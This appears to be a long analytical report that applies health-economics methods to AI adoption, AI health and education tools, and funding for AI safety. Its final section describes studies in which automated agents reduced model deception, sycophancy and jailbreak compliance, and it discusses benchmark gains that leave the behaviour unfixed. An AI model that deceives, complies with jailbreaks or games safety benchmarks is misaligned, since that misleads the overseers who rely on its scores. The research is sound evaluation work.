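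In a year, everyone will know which case is true. A decision-maker who waits will then go ahead only in the good case, and this strategy has an expected value of 1,333 in today's terms. The option to wait is therefore worth 233. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 300 from the bad case but gives up an expected 67 because the benefits of the good case start a year late.

Palmer and Smith also considered a project whose estimated value moves up and down at random over time. The decision-maker should invest only when the value of the benefits reaches β ÷ (β − 1) times the cost. With no upward or downward trend,

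β = ½ + √(¼ + 2ρ ÷ σ²)

where ρ is the discount rate and σ is the yearly standard deviation of the value. At 5% and 10% respectively, β is 3.7 and the benefits must exceed the cost by 37%. An agency that would normally pay £20,000 per QALY should then pay only £14,600 for immediate adoption.

That is a large discount for a modest amount of uncertainty, and it depends on new information arriving without anyone looking for it. Price changes can arrive that way, but finding out whether a treatment works usually takes a study. Eckermann and Willan (2008), in *The option value of delay in health technology assessment*, therefore estimated the option value of delay as the expected value of sample information (EVSI). Where adoption is irreversible, delaying to run a trial is better than adopting without one if the EVSI exceeds the full cost of the trial, including the health that patients lose by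 not getting the new treatment in the meantime. If an agency waits and nobody runs a study, patients still lose that health and the agency learns little.

If adoption is reversible, the agency can adopt the treatment and run the trial at the same time. Eckermann and Willan show that costs of reversal make this less attractive, because the agency will less often find it worthwhile to reverse its decision and will gain less when it does.

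A decision can be hard to reverse even when set-up costs are low. Palmer and Smith give the example of a cheap screening programme that the public comes to expect, so that no government can withdraw it. An AI tutor that a million pupils use every day could be equally hard to withdraw.

### Does early use teach what waiting cannot?

Economists have built similar models for AI, but they disagree about where the evidence comes from. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some industries will be unable to switch back.

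An industry should adopt the new technology once the yearly gain exceeds

μ × λ × η × the loss if disaster strikes and the industry is stuck

Here μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the danger would become apparent, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman set μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms as well. They set λ at 5% and η at 50%. With these values, each industry that adopts the technology initially faces a 0.5% yearly risk that a disaster occurs and it cannot switch back. Such a disaster would cost one to five times the industry's output every year.

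In the model, the estimated probability that the technology is dangerous, μ, falls with each year that passes without a disaster, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Under that policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

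Acemoglu and Lensman explain why a better technology should spread more slowly when the damage from misuse would exceed what the technology produces. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison. The result holds only for damages this large. With smaller damages, faster growth speeds up adoption.

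The figure of 40 years also depends on the starting point. The calculation assumes that the new technology is no better than the old one on the first day, so waiting loses nothing at first. With a 20% initial advantage in the same formula, the first industry adopts the technology in year 3 instead of about year 18, and full adoption comes in year 35 instead of year 43. The case for some early use is therefore much stronger for an AI application that is already useful, although the model still implies decades of caution for the most dangerous industries.

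The more important assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, and think it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used. But they accept that early adoption might increase the risk or teach people how to use the technology safely.

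Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this assumption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. In Gans's model there are two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If AI is harmful and adoption is reversible, society can stop using it in the second period. Full early adoption is then worthwhile when

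b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

where b is the benefit of AI in each period, d is the larger damage if it is harmful, μ is the probability of harm and δ is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of using AI now. The last is the benefit of continuing once experience has shown it to be safe.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and both periods count equally. Without learning, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If society learns from use and can reverse course, the threshold rises to 40%. The table applies Gans's model to two probabilities of harm, assuming a laboratory would detect a real harm half the time.

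| How society learns | Best early adoption at a 20% chance of harm | Best early adoption at a 27% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Full | None |
| From use, reversible | Full | Full |
| From use, irreversible | About two-thirds | About 45% |
| In a laboratory, reversible | Full | None |
| In a laboratory, irreversible | None | None |

At a 27% chance of harm, early use has a negative expected value, but it is the right choice if use is the only way to learn. The same reasoning can justify approval with research for a treatment that looks like poor value. Such cases are unusual in medicine but central to Gans's account of AI.

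The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when conditions outside the laboratory resemble those inside, as with drugs and building materials, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A short test won't show how several years with an AI tutor affect pupils' motivation. For most beneficial AI applications, Gans's case for learning from limited use therefore seems stronger, provided that somebody measures the results and can stop the use.

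The case for learning from early use is much weaker for catastrophe. Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and respond to. In his model, society suffers the damage for one period and then decides what to do in the next. If the first clear sign of harm is the catastrophe itself, that decision comes too late. Early use could still reveal smaller failures that warn of larger ones, but how reliably it would do so is an empirical question that neither model resolves. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage as lost output and treat people as indifferent to risk, so their 40-year figure isn't an estimate for extinction.

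Judging by these models, funding safety work can also change how fast a technology should be adopted. If society learns from laboratory research and adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that reducing the possible damage justifies earlier adoption. A safety grant could then bring forward the benefits of useful applications. If society instead learns from use and can reverse adoption, reducing the damage makes the information from early use less valuable, because there is less harm to discover.

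### A prescribing pilot and a delayed training run

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400 patients, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

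For the first 100 patients, the pilot resembles "only in research", because the AI cannot treat anyone on its own authority. From the 101st patient, it moves towards "approval with research". This order is sensible for a technology with few irrecoverable costs. The state can switch the system off, and the treatments are mild. Real patients will also describe their symptoms in ways that a laboratory test might miss.

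The pilot includes few patients, though. If the AI made a serious error with one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no such error among the first 100. If the error affected one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none among the first 500 would be 61%, even if the physician recognised every mistake. The pilot can therefore reveal common errors but provides little evidence about rare ones. It would also need a comparison group to show whether patients do better than they would with an ordinary appointment.

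Software updates add a further difficulty. Rothery and colleagues (2017) note that rapid small improvements to medical devices make it harder to decide when to pay for them. If Nolla updates its system after the 500th patient, the most careful checks will have covered an older version.

In November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

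Of the four answers, this is closest to rejection, though the company expects to revise it. Claxton and colleagues don't treat delay as a separate answer, because an agency can always reconsider a rejection. Anthropic's separate pause on the general release of new frontier models is more like "only in research", since it lasts until the company's filters against misuse improve. But Anthropic is deciding about its own products, whereas NICE gives the decision to an independent committee.

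In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. If that is right, giving the rest of the world more time is a poor reason for the delay.

A better reason for Anthropic to wait would be to learn or fix something before training begins. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, presents learning during a pause as the main justification for it. Better security could justify a six-week delay by itself, particularly if thieves might copy the finished model, because Anthropic could never recover every copy. But the delay has option value only if what Anthropic finds in those weeks could lead it to change the training run or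 postpone it again.

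## How well can the benefit of speeding up a useful AI application be measured?

Evidence of what AI applications are worth in health care is limited so far. Yet health care should be the easiest field in which to measure this, because it already has the QALY and a long tradition of randomised trials.

### A survey of 258 organisations

Coefficient Giving commissioned a review of AI tools for health to see where its money might do the most good. The review, Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health* (2026), covers 258 organisations, which the researchers found in three or four days of searching in English.

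The researchers first judged how advanced each organisation's technology was. Two chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT, gave every organisation a provisional rating, and the researchers checked the higher ratings against websites, press releases and technical documents. They found that 23 organisations advertised no AI and another 94 advertised it but probably used older methods. Only 73 very probably used frontier AI, meaning large language models and similar general-purpose systems. The researchers could confirm that 25 of those 73 worked in low- and middle-income countries.

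They then grouped the organisations by how each might improve health, built rough cost-effectiveness models for selected organisations in six groups, and judged how much each group needed donors.

| How the AI might improve health | Cost-effectiveness potential | Need for philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting outbreaks earlier | High | High |
| Helping with diagnosis | High, mainly in poorer countries | Low to medium |
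| Supporting clinicians' decisions | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Detecting fake or substandard medicines | Moderate | Medium |
| Making services more efficient | Low to medium | Medium |
| Changing patients' behaviour | Low | Low |

The best organisation was estimated to produce over a thousand times as much health per dollar as the worst. Rethink Priorities withheld the individual figures because the models were exploratory and some assumptions were sensitive, so donors can't compare any of the tools with a cost-effectiveness threshold.

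Part of the range is probably noise. Small changes to inputs such as disease burden or diagnostic performance could shift the estimates meaningfully, and an organisation at the top of such a list is usually there partly by luck.

Location and volume accounted for much of the rest. Tools looked like much better value in poorer countries, where more people are ill and fewer can get care. Seeing more patients also tended to matter more than diagnosing them more accurately. For example, RxAll sells a handheld scanner that checks the chemical composition of medicines, for $6,000 plus $300 a month. The scanner is equally accurate wherever it is used, but in its first year it would cost $3.84 per test for a pharmacy that ran 2,500 tests and 38 cents per test for a distributor that ran 25,000.

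EPIWATCH, an outbreak-detection system at the University of New South Wales, detected a Legionella outbreak in Argentina six days before the World Health Organization did. How much illness those six days could prevent depends on how health officials respond to the warning, and Rethink Priorities found that few studies record the response.

The newest AI tools have the weakest evidence. Organisations with good evaluations mostly use older kinds of AI, and the evaluations usually cover a package that combines the AI with new equipment or staff training. Rethink Priorities modelled the whole package and did not try to isolate the effect of the AI.

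### A trial in sixteen Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a tool based on a large language model, has been tested in a large randomised trial. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses it to check clinicians' notes during visits. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. In the trial it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a generative AI system that supports clinical decisions. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. Physicians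 judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the result probably changed because the share of patients in the AI group varied between clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while another had 90 and 585, so the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted estimate is equivalent to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

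The effect on the clinicians' work was clearer. When experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics, had also found fewer errors with a nearly identical tool. An HTA agency would treat fewer errors as a surrogate outcome. The trial is the best available test of whether this surrogate predicts fewer treatment failures, but its result on that question is inconclusive.

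One reason may be that clinicians often disregarded the advice. In 1,000 consultations with a red alert, experts judged the advice definitely or mostly safe in 92%, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% and ignored it in 23%. Penda's standards of care were also fairly high to begin with, so the AI had less to improve.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

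If Claxton is right, Penda should not drop the tool just because the result was not statistically significant. The AI cost 4 cents per patient, so if the adjusted estimate is right, it prevented treatment failures for $8 each. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the AI cost. Keeping the tool looks sensible for Penda. A clinic without Penda's digital records would also have to pay for software, training and supervision, which the 4 cents does not include.

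The health gain per consultation is tiny, though. Suppose each failure avoided is worth a week in full health, or about 0.02 QALYs. A thousand consultations would then yield 0.1 QALYs, and the tool would have to support 100 million consultations a month to produce 10,000 QALYs a month. Preventing even a few deaths would raise the yield considerably, but only six patients died during the trial, too few to show a difference.

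### Products that change after the appraisal

NICE's methods assume that the product in the trial is the one patients will later get. In *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*, a report for NICE by its Decision Support Unit, Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption often fails for AI. A developer can replace the underlying model, rewrite its instructions, connect it to new data or loosen a safety control. A hospital can change how it uses the tool. Any of these changes can affect patients, and some happen without a new version number.

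Hill and colleagues call the result evidence decay. If a product is updated every month and each update has a 5% chance of materially changing its effect, the chance that a trial still describes the product is 54% after one year and 29% after two. The Kenyan trial stopped enrolling patients in July 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to do better, which is plausible, but clinicians who ignored good advice from the old model may also ignore it from a new one.

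Hill and colleagues recommend that NICE tie its guidance to a particular version, configuration and use, and list in advance the changes that would trigger a review, such as giving the AI more autonomy. Deciding how large a change must be to trigger a review is hard. If the rule is too strict, companies have a reason to make changes quietly, and if it is too loose, harmful changes escape review. NICE would also have to carry out the reviews. Its past guidance often promised a review after a set period, but NICE seldom did one. For products that change often, the report suggests conditional recommendations with monitoring and rules for stopping, a form of approval with research.

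The same tool can also work differently between hospitals, depending on local data quality, staffing, training and other software. The comparator may also be unclear, because some clinicians already use general chatbots without their employer's approval, so the realistic alternative to an approved AI tool may be an unapproved one.

The costs are uncertain as well. Subscription fees can rise with use, and hospitals have to keep paying for monitoring and security. If the AI saves a doctor ten minutes, the benefit depends on what the doctor does with that time. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that health agencies have met most of these problems before, with screening programmes and redesigned services. They consider AI distinctive in how often and how invisibly the product changes.

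### AI tutors in different classrooms

In education, too, the benefit seems to depend on the setting. Three trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors and other AI teaching tools and found gains of very different sizes.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes built half of their lessons around the Gemini model. They set the objectives, put pupils in pairs at a tablet or computer, and led a discussion afterwards. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more.

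In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on the website Khan Academy, which offered an AI tutor called Khanmigo beside each exercise. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Almost every pupil tried the tutor, but the median pupil asked it for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

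The largest gain came from higher education. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. Most of the students' marks came from supervised exams on paper.

The three gains average about 0.22 standard deviations, roughly three times the gain in Tennessee. Chance may explain some of the spread, because the two larger estimates are imprecise. But use also differed. Classes in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, while pupils in Tennessee seldom used their tutor. A funder would do better to model the effect as depending on how teachers and pupils use the tool than to apply the average everywhere. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*,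 after a separate experiment in which the most encouraging results came from combining AI help with a requirement to master each exercise. If so, a funder is paying partly for the lesson plan and the teacher training.

The Tennessee trial also shows why the comparator matters. The programme cost about $15 per pupil a year, far less than human tutoring, but the gains were similar to those that other research had found for Khan Academy without AI. Adding the AI tutor may therefore have achieved almost nothing, even though the programme as a whole produced a small improvement at low cost.

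Both school trials also tested products that changed during the study. Google replaced the Gemini model for the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, and Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically in January 2026.

### Paying for an earlier start

A good trial shows what an application does for its users, but a funder also has to ask what would have happened without the grant. More than 200 of the organisations in Rethink Priorities' review are for-profit businesses, and many of them would presumably build their products anyway, in which case the funder is paying for an earlier start.

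Suppose an application will produce 10,000 QALYs a month once it is in full use, and has no effect on the risk of a catastrophe. A $30 million grant makes it available six months sooner. The gain is

months gained × monthly benefit in full use = 6 × 10,000 = 60,000 QALYs

and the cost is $500 per QALY. If the funder instead claimed credit for the first ten years of benefit, the gain would be 1.2 million QALYs and the cost would appear to be $25 each. That is wrong by a factor of 20, because patients would have had 114 of those 120 months of benefit without the grant. The error could easily change the decision. A foundation that can buy QALYs elsewhere for $100 should turn down the grant at $500, but would accept it at $25.

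The formula uses the benefit at full use, even though most products spread slowly, because the grant makes the application available six months earlier without changing how fast it spreads. Patients therefore eventually gain six more months of the full benefit.

This stops being true if a better product arrives before the application has finished spreading. Suppose use grows steadily for two years, and a replacement appears one year after the company would have launched without the grant. With the grant, the application is then used for 18 months instead of 12, but use is still growing during the extra six months. The gain falls to 37,500 QALYs, and the cost rises to $800 per QALY. AI products become obsolete quickly, so funders will often need this correction.

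| What would have happened without the grant | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on the same date | 0 | No gain at any price |
| Launch one month later | 10,000 | $3,000 |
| Launch six months later | 60,000 | $500 |
| Launch two years later | 240,000 | $125 |
| Launch ten years later | 1,200,000 | $25 |

The funder won't know which row is right. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company would launch the application six months later and a 20% chance that nobody would for ten years. The expected gain is 288,000 QALYs, at about $104 each. The less likely case contributes 83% of that gain, so the funder should focus more on whether anyone else would build the application than on whether the usual delay is five months or seven.

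### Estimating the months gained

An estimate of how much time a grant would save can start with commercial incentives. Rethink Priorities rated diagnostic tools as having high potential but a low to medium need for philanthropy, because companies already sell them in rich countries. A grant for another diagnostic tool there might make it available a few weeks sooner, while a grant to adapt one for rural clinics in a poor country could save years, since most of the advanced organisations in the review had no confirmed presence in such places.

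Outbreak detection has few paying customers. EPIWATCH's main philanthropic grant was about to end, and it had no long-term funding, when Rethink Priorities reviewed it in late 2025. It could continue in its current form for $1 million to $1.5 million a year. If EPIWATCH would otherwise close, a funder can claim credit for more than a few months of its benefit, but not all of it, because other systems such as HealthMap do similar work.

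The funder should also find out what is causing the delay. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) argues that AI's effect on poorer countries depends on which constraints hold them back. If engineers finish an application six months early but the health ministry buys software only once a year, the ministry may buy it no sooner, or a full year sooner if the application meets an earlier deadline. Paying for more engineers is a poor use of money if the clinics have no reliable internet.

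Past grants can provide better evidence than guesswork about how much funding speeds up an application. A foundation could record when the applicants it rejected launched their products anyway, and compare those dates with the launches it funded. The comparison would be fairest among applicants who narrowly succeeded or failed. If a programme can't start everywhere at once, the foundation could choose the first districts by lottery and see how soon the others get a similar tool from somebody else.

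Value-of-information analysis gives an upper limit on what such inquiries are worth. In the example with the 20% chance, a foundation that can buy QALYs elsewhere for $100 each would get 300,000 of them for its $30 million. The grant is expected to yield only 288,000, so on present evidence the foundation should refuse it. If the foundation could first learn whether anyone else would build the application, it would pay only if nobody else would, and would then gain 900,000 QALYs more than the money could buy elsewhere. Since the chance of this is 20%, the information is worth 180,000 QALYs, or $18 million.

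No inquiry could settle the question completely, but three months of interviews with companies, investors and health ministries would cost far less than $18 million. The delay would lose 30,000 QALYs if the foundation then made the grant, but the expected loss is only 6,000 because it might not make the grant.

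## Can AI safety work be given a cost per unit of benefit?

A funder can calculate a cost per QALY for AI safety work by multiplying three numbers and dividing the price of the grant by the result:

expected benefit = baseline risk × share of the risk removed × loss avoided

The baseline risk is the probability of a catastrophe without the grant, given the safety work that companies, governments and other donors will do anyway. The share removed is the fraction of that risk that the grant eliminates. The loss avoided is the harm the catastrophe would cause, measured in QALYs or money.

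Suppose a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, who would lose 30 QALYs each on average, or 150 billion in total. If the risk is 1% and a $100 million grant removes one ten-thousandth of that risk, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.0001 × 150 billion = 150,000 QALYs, at a cost of about $670 per QALY. The table gives the cost per QALY for other values, without discounting.

| Share of the risk removed by $100 million | Baseline risk 0.1% | Baseline risk 1% | Baseline risk 5% |
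|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $670 | $67 | $13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $6,700 | $670 | $130 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $67,000 | $6,700 | $1,300 |

The loss has the best evidence of the three inputs, at least for deaths among people now alive, because demographers know how many people are alive and roughly how long they would otherwise live. The baseline risk comes from surveys and forecasts, whose estimates vary widely. The share removed is the weakest input, since nobody has observed a grant reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe.

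When an input is this uncertain, NICE lets analysts look for a "switching value", the value at which the decision would change. If a foundation can buy QALYs elsewhere for $100 each and the baseline risk is 1%, the switching value is 1/1,500 of that risk, so the foundation only has to judge whether the grant would remove more than that.

NICE warns against this method when the uncertain input is highly correlated with another important one, as it probably is here. If advanced AI is hard to control, the risk is high and each grant removes a smaller share of it. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the easy one, the risk is 0.2% and the grant removes 0.18% of it. In the hard one, the risk is 1.8% and the grant removes 0.02% of it. Multiplying the average risk (1%) by the average share removed (0.1%) overstates the expected benefit almost threefold.

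### What a small chance of death is worth

Economists who want the answer in money usually replace the QALY with the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that is the value of a statistical life. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

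In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Jones applies a value of $10 million per life to the risk from AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

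In Jones's model, people decide how much of their income to spend on safety over ten years. At the end of that time, a single catastrophe may kill everyone. The chance of it depends on their spending:

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ˣ]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and X is total spending in years of GDP. The parameter ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half, so spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The main calculation gives no weight to future generations.

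With these values, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and it is 7.2% if a year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of the removable risk. In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of the runs, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

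The figures in this draft, dated March 2025, appear to contain an error of units, because the model seems to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Jones values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk.

Recalculating with the cost of all ten years lowers the best level of spending to zero at Jones's main values, because the first dollar buys about 42 cents of benefit. The best level would also be zero for most of the simulated combinations. But at a higher risk of 5%, the lower of two medians that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the recalculated model supports spending about 8% of GDP a year.

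Even with the units corrected, no data support the value assumed for ξ, the effect of spending. Jones says only that it "seems plausible" that 1% more spending would lower the probability of extinction by at least 0.01% of its value. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks beside that assumption in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He also doubted that safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI is developed. If a safety measure delays a useful medical tool, the lost QALYs should count against it, but Jones's model omits them.

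### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the United States should spend up to $400 billion over a decade on a list of measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to calculate a 17% risk of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. Since at least five people in nine would die, they put the average American's chance of being killed this way in the next ten years at about 1%.

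Shulman and Thornley then assume that the package lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. They chose deliberately cautious inputs. With $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-point reduction they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

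A footnote repeats the calculation in QALYs. At $100,000 per QALY, the benefit is $412 billion, so the package costs about $97,000 per QALY and narrowly meets the threshold. At $50,000, a threshold often cited in American medicine, the package would have to reduce the risk by almost 0.2 percentage points. All these figures count only American lives. A foundation that valued everyone equally would count roughly 25 times as many lives for the same money.

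The weak point is again the assumption about how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the thought experiment only restates the assumption more vividly. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more space.

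The result also can't be read as a price for AI safety. In Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs, AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of about $320 billion, and most of the rest goes to biology. The pandemic measures could provide all of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley argue that those measures would be worth buying even if they only prevented pandemics on the scale of Covid-19.

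A blog post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies their method to AI separately. It uses a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Removing 1% of that risk would be worth up to $8.4 billion to the American government. At that value, a $100 million grant would break even if it removed 1/8,400 of the risk. The post calls it "pretty likely" that good enough projects exist but doesn't identify any.

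### Counting years of research

In its 2023 models of training programmes, described in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety counted quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) rather than estimating the share of risk removed, which is harder. One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them).

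For each person, the model multiplies research time by weights for role, ability, relevance and productivity, by the chance of staying in AI, and by a discount for delay. It sums the results over a career and subtracts the total expected without the programme. In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a safety researcher for 58 years, so the programme produces 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

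The full model gives 340 QARYs per $1 million for undergraduate research stipends, 170 for paying a talented scientist directly, 140 for a student group at a leading university and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students. One year of the scientist's work counts as 84 QARYs, mainly because the scientist is assumed to have ten times the average ability and to work on a topic with ten times the standard relevance.

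The obvious difficulty is the weights, which count a professor as ten scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of one. The report on the model calls most of the assumptions "first-pass guesses". The model also treats research done next year as 20% less valuable than research done today. The student group ranks first among the student programmes at a much higher discount rate and ties for last at a very low one.

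Like the QALY, the QARY multiplies time by a quality weight. But its weights come from the judgement of the Center's staff and other practitioners, not from surveys of the general public. It also measures years of research, which are only an input, whereas a year of good health is a benefit in itself. The unit omits policy work and doesn't account for whether the research succeeds or whether a developer uses it.

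A funder needs to know how much risk a QARY removes to compare a training programme with a clinical tool, but may not need to know it to compare two training programmes, because the same conversion applies to both. At 170 QARYs per $1 million, $100 million would buy 17,000. For that spending to remove one part in 1,500 of the risk, each QARY would have to remove about one 25-millionth of it, and there is no study from which to judge whether a QARY removes more or less than that.

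### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

Evaluators could also measure whether safety research makes AI systems behave better in tests. The test scores would be a surrogate endpoint, like blood pressure in a trial of a drug meant to prevent strokes.

A surrogate can mislead even when it predicts the outcome well. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure but damage the heart. The best protection is the trial evidence that NICE ranks highest. Researchers usually have to combine several trials to get this evidence, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, a paper on kidney disease.

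Agencies often accept weaker evidence than this. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, a review of 18 NICE cancer appraisals, found 37 surrogates. Evidence from randomised trials supported 11 of them, and the appraisals reported a measure of association with the final outcome for only 6. NICE sets no minimum for this association, whereas Germany's agency asks for a correlation whose confidence interval lies entirely above 0.85.

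Safety researchers can now improve test scores quickly and cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten failures to reduce in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores on several benchmarks and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

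For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods did better in almost all of the open-ended audits, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. That comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. At $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost only $960 in model fees.

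A funder can already calculate a cost per unit of improvement on a benchmark, but that improvement may not lower the risk of catastrophe. A link is plausible, since a model that deceives people less should be easier to supervise, but plausibility is the lowest of NICE's three levels of support for a surrogate. Chen and colleagues call their evaluations "only proxies" for misbehaviour in real use, and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. The results on unseen benchmarks and audits show only that one surrogate predicts another. The gains did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark, so a score can improve without the behaviour being fixed.

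*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's overall ability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which general capability gains are mistaken for progress on safety. If a more capable model is also more dangerous, the surrogate could improve as safety worsens. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are less open to this objection because they compare the same model before and after a short period of training.

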